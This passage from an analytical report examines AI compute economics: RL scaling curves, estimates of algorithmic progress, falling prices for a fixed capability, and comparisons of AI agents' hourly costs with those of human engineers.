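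Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, which have few data points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain in performance, so if OpenAI doubled its slope, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to 100-fold. However, those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they show that the slope can change but don't establish what it is at the frontier.

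Progress since October 2025 also counts against Ord's wider conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. In November 2026 Epoch AI still found the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year. Ord thought pretraining had stalled, but it has kept improving too, according to the loss record for OpenAI's models that Pachocki published the same month. We can infer little from this about the slope for RL alone, since developers improved everything at once.

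Khatri and colleagues ran the most careful public test of that slope. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B measures how steep the curve is. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

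Solving this formula for compute gives a different kind of cost curve. If *f* is the share of the possible gain that a developer wants,

C = C_mid × (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/B)

With B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9 times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes 99 times as much. No amount of compute reaches the ceiling, but a better method can raise it. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer at higher precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so a pass rate of 0.55, which no amount of compute could have reached before, became attainable. Other changes, such as keeping the chips busier, made the model approach the ceiling faster but hardly changed the ceiling itself. Some methods that were ahead with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts.

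It is hard to tell from a partial curve whether a ceiling is near. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to the remaining error on mathematics problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both fitted the observed range well. The straight line must eventually fail because it passes 100%, but the data do not show at what amount of compute. The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems, and a developer can start a new curve by adding harder problems or using a larger model.

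*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that larger models learn more from each FLOP of RL, though the advantage levels off as size grows. But a larger model also makes fewer attempts for the same budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) found that results depend on how a developer splits the budget between generating attempts, updating the model and grading the answers, so the size of an RL budget alone does not determine how good the model will be.

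An analyst also cannot simply add a pretraining curve to an RL curve, because RL works better on a better-pretrained model. The cost of reaching a given level is the lowest total cost across all ways of dividing the budget between the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) searched for the best division in very small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share, with the best RL share rising at first and then falling. Both results suggest that no sensible developer would increase RL a millionfold on an unchanged base model, which is the extreme case in Ord's argument.

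### Trading training for running compute

A developer can also reach a given score with a model that was trained with less compute but works longer on each answer. At Ord's exchange rate, 1,000 times the running compute substitutes for 100 times the training compute, so each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 32 times the running compute.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer. To match a model with ten times the training budget, the developer could spend $900 million more on training or 32 cents per answer. If the better-trained model also costs one cent per answer, the extra training pays for itself after about 2.9 billion answers. A company with a popular chatbot may pass that number quickly. A laboratory with 1,000 hard questions would spend only $320 on longer answers, so it makes sense that the hardest tasks first become possible at a high price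 per task. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, which costs more up front but saves money on every answer.

Running compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ord notes that on some benchmarks scores stop rising below 80%, however long the model works. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of running compute had made possible before. Ord also credits RL with making long reasoning useful. In one early comparison, the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as much text as the base model, and most of its gain came from this. A training cost for a given score therefore means little without the running budget used to reach that score.

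### How far to trust the curve

Extrapolation can go badly wrong even when a formula fits the data well. On the invented curve at the start of this section, runs of 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP have losses of 3.08, 2.50 and 2.13. A second formula, with E = 1.3 and *b* = 0.083, matches all three to within 0.02, which is easy to mistake for noise. The two formulas give very different costs for lower losses:

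| Target loss | FLOP if E = 1.5, *b* = 0.1 | FLOP if E = 1.3, *b* = 0.083 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| 1.75 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 |
| 1.60 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 470 |

The disagreement hardly matters for a run ten times the size of the largest one, but for the lowest target it determines whether anyone could afford the run. The RL evidence supports even less extrapolation, because Khatri and colleagues tested their largest forecast over only a doubling of compute.

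Converting loss into ability adds another error, because a small mistake about the loss at which a skill appears causes a large mistake in the estimated compute. Suppose a developer expects a model to learn some skill at a loss of 1.75, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.70 to 1.80. On the first formula, reaching 1.70 takes 9 times as much compute as expected, and reaching 1.80 takes a sixth as much.

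Post-training makes loss even more misleading. GPT-4o and o3 are almost level in the loss figures Kaplan compared, so an analyst who counted o3's full training cost but measured the result by pretraining loss would conclude that OpenAI's extra spending had achieved nothing.

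## Measuring how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

A scaling law describes the methods of one date. To measure how fast the cost curve moves, an analyst picks a result, such as GPT-4's score on some test, and holds it fixed. The analyst then finds the cheapest system that reaches it at each date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost. The slope gives an annual factor, which for two dates is

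annual factor = (earlier cost ÷ later cost)^(1 ÷ years between them)

A factor of 3 means the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. Researchers also quote halving times. A cost that halves every eight months falls by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 8), or about 2.8, each year.

The simplest case is GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which took a week and cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can now train a model that scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on the same 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

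The fall has not been steady. Karpathy's project, nanochat, has a public leaderboard for this run, and the best time dropped from 3.04 to 2.76 hours within a week in early 2026. By mid-March it was 1.65 hours, according to the code-analysis site RepoPilot, after a change of training data and what looks like an automated search for better settings. At the same hourly price, that run costs about $40. The cost fell by almost half in six weeks once people were competing to lower it, which few people had any reason to do in earlier years.

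*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly divides the 600-fold saving among cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), fitting the program to the chips (2.5) and better training data (8). These factors are guesses that multiply to 600. If the hardware figure is about right, everything else contributed a factor of 100, or 1.9 a year.

### Training compute for a fixed loss

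Few old models have had a leaderboard like GPT-2's, so researchers mostly infer the trend from published results. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had reported a loss on one of three standard bodies of text. They then took Hoffmann's formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the amount of text D, and replaced N with an effective size that grows over time:

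effective N = N × e^(g × years since the start)

They did the same for D. A model of fixed size then performs as if it were a little larger each year, and the values of *g* that best fit the published losses give the rate of progress. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Most writers round this to 3.

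Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain that large in their data, and that they could not separate better algorithms from better data. They also found that developers' spending on more compute explained between 60% and 95% of the improvement in models over the period.

The method assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled, and Parker Whitfill has shown that this can seriously bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to model size, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the developers with the best methods have little compute, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, acknowledges that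 true progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can avoid this bias because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss after each swap. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the main design before 2017, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings. With published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total came to about 76, far below 22,000.

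They found most of the missing gain by training both LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the size of leading models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting Kaplan's advice on model size cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains reduce compute by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year since 2012.

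A hypothetical example shows why the advantage grows. Suppose the removable loss falls as C^(−0.08) with an old method and as C^(−0.10) with a new one. The factor by which the new method saves compute then grows as C^(0.10 ÷ 0.08 − 1), or C^0.25. If the new method saves a factor of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it saves a factor of 50 at 10²⁰ and 500 at 10²⁴, even with no further inventions. If developers increase their compute fivefold each year, an analyst who compares their models with the old method will report that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year.

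The rate therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary Transformer, because mixture-of-experts saves the same factor of 2 at every size. A developer who already uses Transformers gets only that constant saving. If budgets stopped growing, part of the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too.

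This evidence is weaker at large scale. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent gains and easier to explain by better data.

Patel and Han tested the role of data directly by taking published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and training the recipes of some years on the text of others. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The builders of the 2025 collection started from a scrape of the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out the text that improves models most. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements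 in model recipes cut it by 3.7. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so we can multiply them to get a combined factor of 44, or 1.9 a year. This matches the rate for GPT-2 excluding hardware gains, though both comparisons start from GPT-2 and draw on much of the same public research.

Patel and Han expect the split to be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can still learn from worse text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Many changes to model recipes are meant to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which doesn't reduce the compute needed for a 10¹⁹ FLOP run. Grok 4 used about 50 million times that much compute.

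### Catching up with a past result

Estimates based on recent models are far higher. They use an approach that Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", in which the analyst picks a level of capability, lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line to them. Aaron Scher did this in 2025 for a range of levels on an index of ten benchmarks. The training compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and the average, weighted toward levels with more data, was about 60. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

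Trend lines fitted to only a few record-setting models can be implausibly steep. For one of Scher's capability levels, the line showed the required compute falling by a factor of 30,000 a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year. More likely, xAI had used more compute than the result required. Errors in the compute estimates can also make the lines too steep, because a model is likely to set a record if its compute is underestimated.

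Even without such outliers, there is good reason to expect catching up to be faster than threefold a year, because these estimates include some of the gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on tests such as GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

Followers can also train on the output of a stronger model, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT for 3% of the training compute. This 33-fold saving excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. If a leader spends $100 million to reach some level of capability and a follower copies it for $3 million, the cost of that level has fallen 33-fold for followers. The leader's next model is no cheaper, because there is no better model to copy yet.

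The rate that matters for estimating *r* is how much further a frontier developer's budget goes with this year's methods than with last year's. It is harder to measure because hardly anyone trains an outdated design at today's scale. One approach is to compare models trained with similar compute instead of models with similar results. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From this and similar comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the same compute goes 2 to 5 times further each year.

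Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that this probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Training becomes 1.5 times more efficient, but this only recovers what the company lost when it added chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by the engineers' gain would therefore overestimate progress.

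Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency across all of training improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. That is hard to reconcile with how much the two designs have in common. Better data and gains that grow with scale might explain the difference, but Epoch AI is not sure they are enough. Progress may also have been slower in the earlier years.

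### The price of running a model

Developers publish their prices per token, so data on running costs are better than data on training costs. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI used these prices in 2025 to track the lowest price of matching older models on six benchmarks. The table shows the models that set a new low price for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

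| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows the price falling by a factor of 40 a year, while using only the first and last prices gives a factor of 27. Neither figure describes the data well, because the price fell almost 300-fold in fourteen months and then hardly changed for the next seven.

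Across all the benchmarks and score levels, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The fastest decline, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four models, released within seven months of each other. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of 62, and the annual figure of 900 assumes that the fall continued at the same pace for a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would last.

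A price per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new reasoning model writes five times as many tokens, the task costs half as much as before. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took the lowest token prices from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They had only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The third benchmark was a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition.

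They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The middle term accounts for better models costing more. β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score, and with natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Their main results use only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price, because a buyer who cares only about those two things would ignore the rest.

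| Benchmark | Annual fall in price, all developers | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

The open-weight columns help separate technical progress from shrinking profits. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies compete to offer it and none can charge much more than it costs them. On AIME, the price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year for open models and 11.7 for all models, which leaves a factor of 2.5 that may come from lower margins. On GPQA Diamond, this factor is only 1.2. Cheaper hardware accounts for another factor of 1.4. The remaining factor is about 3 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute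 to algorithms, a category that here includes better data and distillation.

*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, which uses MMLU scores, also suggests that shrinking margins explain part of the fall in prices. Open-model prices fell more slowly than prices overall, and their rate of decline varied less across quality levels. Prices dropped sharply around May 2024, possibly because other developers were responding to cheap open models.

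The figure of 3 depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than they would expect from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest that the developers of the beaten models were aiming at something else, such as speed. For programming, the interval is wide enough to include no fall in price.

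The rate also varies with the score. In the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, and in the lowest by a factor of 1.7. The authors suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may explain the faster fall at the top. The history of GPT-4's score suggests another possible reason, which is that the first model to reach a score is often large and expensive, and most of the saving comes soon afterwards. An analyst who applies the top band's rate to a capability that is several years old will probably overestimate how much cheaper it can still become.

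### Why the newest models cost more to run

While fixed scores became cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold because developers use more computation to reach higher scores:

growth in the best model's running cost = extra cost of the higher score at last year's prices ÷ annual fall in the price of a fixed score

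If the price of a fixed score falls to a fifth in a year while the best model becomes three times as expensive to run, the new best score would have cost 15 times as much as the old one at last year's prices. The range of 3 to 18 is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

Suppose today's best model does a task for $100. The table shows the price of that task over time at both ends of the range in *The Price of Progress*. It also shows the cost of always using the newest model on the hardest task it can do, assuming the slowest of the growth rates.

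| Year | Same task, price falls 5 times a year | Same task, price falls 10 times a year | Newest model, cost rises 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $20 | $10 | $300 |
| 2 | $4 | $1 | $900 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $2,700 |

After three years the two prices differ by a factor of eight, although the interval for GPQA Diamond includes both rates. The task would cost about $20 at the lowest band's rate of 1.7, and a third of a cent at the highest band's rate of 31.

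This helps settle part of a disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI. Ord saw the growing amount of computation that models use to answer as a lasting cost, because users pay for it with every task. Epoch AI replied that the price of any given capability falls fast, so the cost may be temporary. That is right for a company whose needs stay the same, but one that always wants the best model faces the high cost again with each release.

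Test scores have therefore risen partly because developers are willing to spend more. Among the models in the main sample, the log-odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. On AIME, holding the price constant reduced the yearly rise much less, from 2.6 to 2.2. They suggest that reinforcement learning has helped more with mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't necessarily make each answer more expensive.

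In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models by market tier and found that list prices per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which are annual declines by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6. A tier is not a fixed capability, since this year's economy model is much better than last year's. Buyers have received most of the progress as better answers rather than lower prices.

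### Choosing a rate

The published rates differ by more than a factor of ten largely because they measure different things.

| What stays fixed | What falls | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | training compute | 2.7 | Ho and colleagues |
| Scores of small models, 2019–2025 | training compute | 1.9 | Patel and Han |
| GPT-2's score, 2019–2026 | cost of training | 2.5 | Willison |
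| Scores of recent models, 2023–2025 | training compute, by catching up | 16 to 60 | Scher |
| Benchmark scores, to early 2025 | price per token | 9 to 900 | Epoch AI |
| Benchmark scores, 2024–2025 | price of the whole test | 5 to 10 | *The Price of Progress* |

Even the right kind of estimate can overstate how fast costs fall, for two reasons. The first is that a developer may have saved on training only by spending more on running the model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much running compute to reach the same score, close to the 32 times that Ord's figures imply. An analyst who counts only training will report this as a tenfold saving, even if a heavily used service ends up costing more in total.

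The other problem is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A small model trained on similar questions can match a larger one's score without matching it on other tasks, so the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the capability. Epoch AI thinks this inflates the estimates only slightly, because models also improve on tasks their developers did not target, but nobody has measured the effect. Comparing the models on a test released after both of them can reduce it.

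An employer who wants to know what a job will cost in two years should start with the price of the whole task and apply the rate of decline measured for similar work of similar difficulty. A developer planning the next frontier model should assume a much slower decline than the catch-up figures, perhaps a factor of 2 to 5 a year, and slower still if its compute budget stops growing. The catch-up rate can be used to estimate how soon smaller groups could train a model as good as today's best. If the compute needed to match a $1 billion training run falls by a factor of 3 a year, the same result costs about $37 million after three years, or $1 million if the factor is 10, before counting any fall in chip prices.

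## Comparing the cost of AI agents with the cost of people

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Agents and people both cost more for a day's work than for an hour's, so an employer choosing between them needs to compare their hourly costs. An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. If an agent costs $6 to run on a task that would take a skilled person two hours, its hourly cost is $3, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

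This figure had received little attention until Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), whether it was rising or falling. If the longest task that agents can do triples in length every year and its cost also triples, replacing an hour of human work costs the same as before. If the cost grows faster than the length, new agents can do longer tasks, but at prices that fewer and fewer employers would pay. A forecast based on time horizons, the task lengths that models complete with a 50% success rate, would then predict when agents could do a job without predicting when they would be worth their price.

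### Ord's estimate

Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, rather than METR's total spending on each model, because METR lets agents run until their results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. The chart shows the time horizon each model reaches as the budget per task grows, with both on logarithmic scales. Every constant hourly cost is a straight line on it. Human engineers roughly follow the line for $120 an hour, since eight hours of their work costs about eight times as much as one. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

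Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point" is where lengthening the horizon by 1% requires a 10% larger budget. He also read hourly costs from other points on some of the curves.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
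| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its limit | $350 |
| Human engineer | any length | $120 |

At both the sweet spot and the saturation point, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly depends on spending that cannot keep growing. The cost of running the best model on fixed benchmarks also rose at least threefold a year, while the human cost of answering the same questions stayed the same, which gives his view some independent support.

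Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart has few models, and he judged the correlations by eye and did not plot hourly cost against release date. Some models don't submit an answer until the budget has almost run out, which distorts their curves. The prices may also be wrong for OpenAI's newer reasoning models, which are the ones in the table that cost as much as an engineer or more. METR had estimated their costs from those of the older o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower.

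### The reply: a budget is not a price

A reply published in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the cost of each run from its token count and public token prices, then divided by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it used the successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's horizon. For current models, the median run cost roughly 3% of what a person would, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's wage of $120. This share was no higher for newer models than for older ones. Among successful runs, it was also no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

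The reply mainly objects that Ord divided the budget needed for long tasks by a shorter horizon. METR fits the horizon to a model's results on all tasks, so a success on an eight-hour task raises it even if the horizon is under two hours. That success requires a budget per task large enough for eight-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, or roughly $1 an hour. But it needed a budget of $10 or more per task before its fitted horizon reached that range, and $10 divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours is over $6 an hour. The reply estimates that Ord's method exaggerates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

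The criticism is sound, because an employer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not for the maximum it is allowed to use. With the reply's token prices, a calculation like Ord's gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is still below an engineer's wage. So o1's prices probably account for much of the $350 and $120 in Ord's table.

One weakness of the reply is that its 3% figure comes only from successful runs. The long tasks that an agent completes are probably the cheaper ones, and the employer has to pay for the failures too. Including failed runs hardly changed the medians for most models but raised them for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which cost a lot to run on tasks they fail.

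A further test in the reply largely avoids this problem. The author estimated the longest task that each model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending limit set as a fraction of the human cost. Since 2024 this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits as tight as 1/32. Stopping every run at 1/32 of the human cost also limits the cost of failures, so if a success takes two runs on average, it costs at most 1/16 of what a person would charge. If hourly costs had been rising as Ord feared, the horizon should have grown more slowly under the tightest limit. The tight limits exclude some models, so those trends are based on fewer data points.

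Failures can still cost the employer far more than tokens do. Suppose an employer has an agent try each task once, at 3% of the human cost, and has a person do the tasks it fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average cost per task is 53% of the human cost. Making the agent free would save 3 percentage points, while raising its success rate to 80% would save 30.

### Longer tasks or more effort per task

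Ord commented on a draft of the reply, and had already responded publicly to a similar criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) argued that agents may cost more to run because they are doing larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or because they are using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes them less competitive with people. Greenblatt illustrated the distinction with invented curves and suspected that progress in 2025 had mostly been of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

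Ord answered that newer models do not always beat older ones, since o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three are limited to a few tokens. He added that even if a new model did beat the old one at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point could both have higher hourly costs. That is possible for the saturation point but not for the sweet spot, which is the budget where hourly cost is lowest. At the old model's sweet-spot budget, the new model would have a longer horizon and so a lower hourly cost, and its own sweet spot would be at least as low. To see how the cost at the saturation point can rise, suppose an old model can do tasks of at most one hour, for $5, and a new one does them for $3 and can also do eight-hour tasks for $80. The hourly cost at the saturation point rises from $5 to $10, although no task has become more expensive.

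Greenblatt also pointed out that METR's curves show how an agent performs when it is cut off early, rather than the best it could do on a small budget. An agent that knew it had only $1 might work differently. Ord agreed. This limitation casts the most doubt on the sweet spots, because they lie at low budgets. It also suggests that the reply's spending limits underestimate what agents can do cheaply.

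### The cost of retrying until the job is done

An employer who needs a finished job can keep running the agent until it succeeds. The expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Erol and colleagues named this the "cost-of-pass", and METR (2026) gives the formula in a review of ways to measure agents.

To apply it, we need to know how the chance of success falls with task length. Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per hour of task, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If *h* is the model's time horizon, the chance of success on a task of *T* hours is then 2^(−*T*/*h*), and one success takes 2^(*T*/*h*) attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c* per hour of task and checking the result is free,

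cost of one success = *c* × *T* × 2^(*T*/*h*)

The hourly cost is 2*c* for a task as long as the horizon and 16*c* for one four times as long. It reaches a human wage *w* when

*T* = *h* × log₂(*w* ÷ *c*)

If an agent's attempt costs $3.60 and a person costs $120, the limit is about five times the horizon. Halving the price of an attempt raises the limit to six times the horizon, while doubling the horizon doubles the limit.

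The formula also implies that an agent can reach cost parity with a person on a given job within months, even if tokens don't get any cheaper and the horizon grows smoothly. If each attempt at an eight-hour task costs $10 per hour and the agent has a two-hour horizon, success costs $160 an hour, a third more than the engineer. If the horizon doubles twice, which takes about seven months at METR's recent pace, the cost drops to $20 an hour, a sixth of the engineer's wage.

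Gus Hamilton has since refitted METR's data with a failure rate that falls as tasks get longer, and Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, and a later update, worked out what this does to costs. The average number of attempts becomes

2^((*T*/*h*)^κ)

where κ is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. Hamilton's estimates are 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table uses 0.7 and an attempt cost of $3.60 per hour of task.

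| Task length | Attempts, constant failure rate | Attempts, falling rate | Hourly cost, constant rate | Hourly cost, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 2 | 2 | $7 | $7 |
| 2 horizons | 4 | 3.1 | $14 | $11 |
| 4 horizons | 16 | 6.2 | $58 | $22 |
| 8 horizons | 256 | 19.5 | $922 | $70 |

The two assumptions fit the data about equally well, because few measurements exist for tasks much longer than a model's horizon. But for a task eight times as long as the horizon, the agent costs either eight times as much as an engineer or a little over half as much, depending on the assumption.

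The figures in both columns are probably too low, because they assume that every task of a given length is equally hard for the agent. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The easy tasks take an average of 1.1 attempts per success and the hard ones 10, so the overall average is 5.6. Calculating from the average success rate of 50% would give only two. If the agent can never do some of the tasks, no number of retries will complete them all.

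Retrying also requires someone to recognise a correct answer. Stakenborg assumes that reviewing an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. At $150 an hour for the reviewer, each attempt costs $30 to review for every hour the task would take a person, more than the $17.60 she assumes for the agent. Even if the agent were free, reviewing its attempts would cost more than paying a person to do the task when the task is longer than 2.3 horizons if the failure rate is constant, or 3.3 horizons if κ is 0.7.

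*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much a checker helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Even the lower figure counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and an employer without a checker could not tell whether any was.

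Cheap checks also make it possible to split up a long job. Under a constant failure rate, a task four horizons long costs 16*c* an hour if done in one piece, but 2*c* an hour if split into four one-horizon pieces that are each checked separately. Programmers can often do this with automated tests, which may partly explain why coding agents found customers early. A job is much harder to divide if its mistakes only become visible at the end.

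### Newer measurements of spending

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether newer models need more tokens for the same work. They gave up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks compared, with no clear change on the other two. Gains were more consistent in solving harder tasks and in solving the same tasks more reliably. This supports the reply to Ord, although token counts omit price differences between models.

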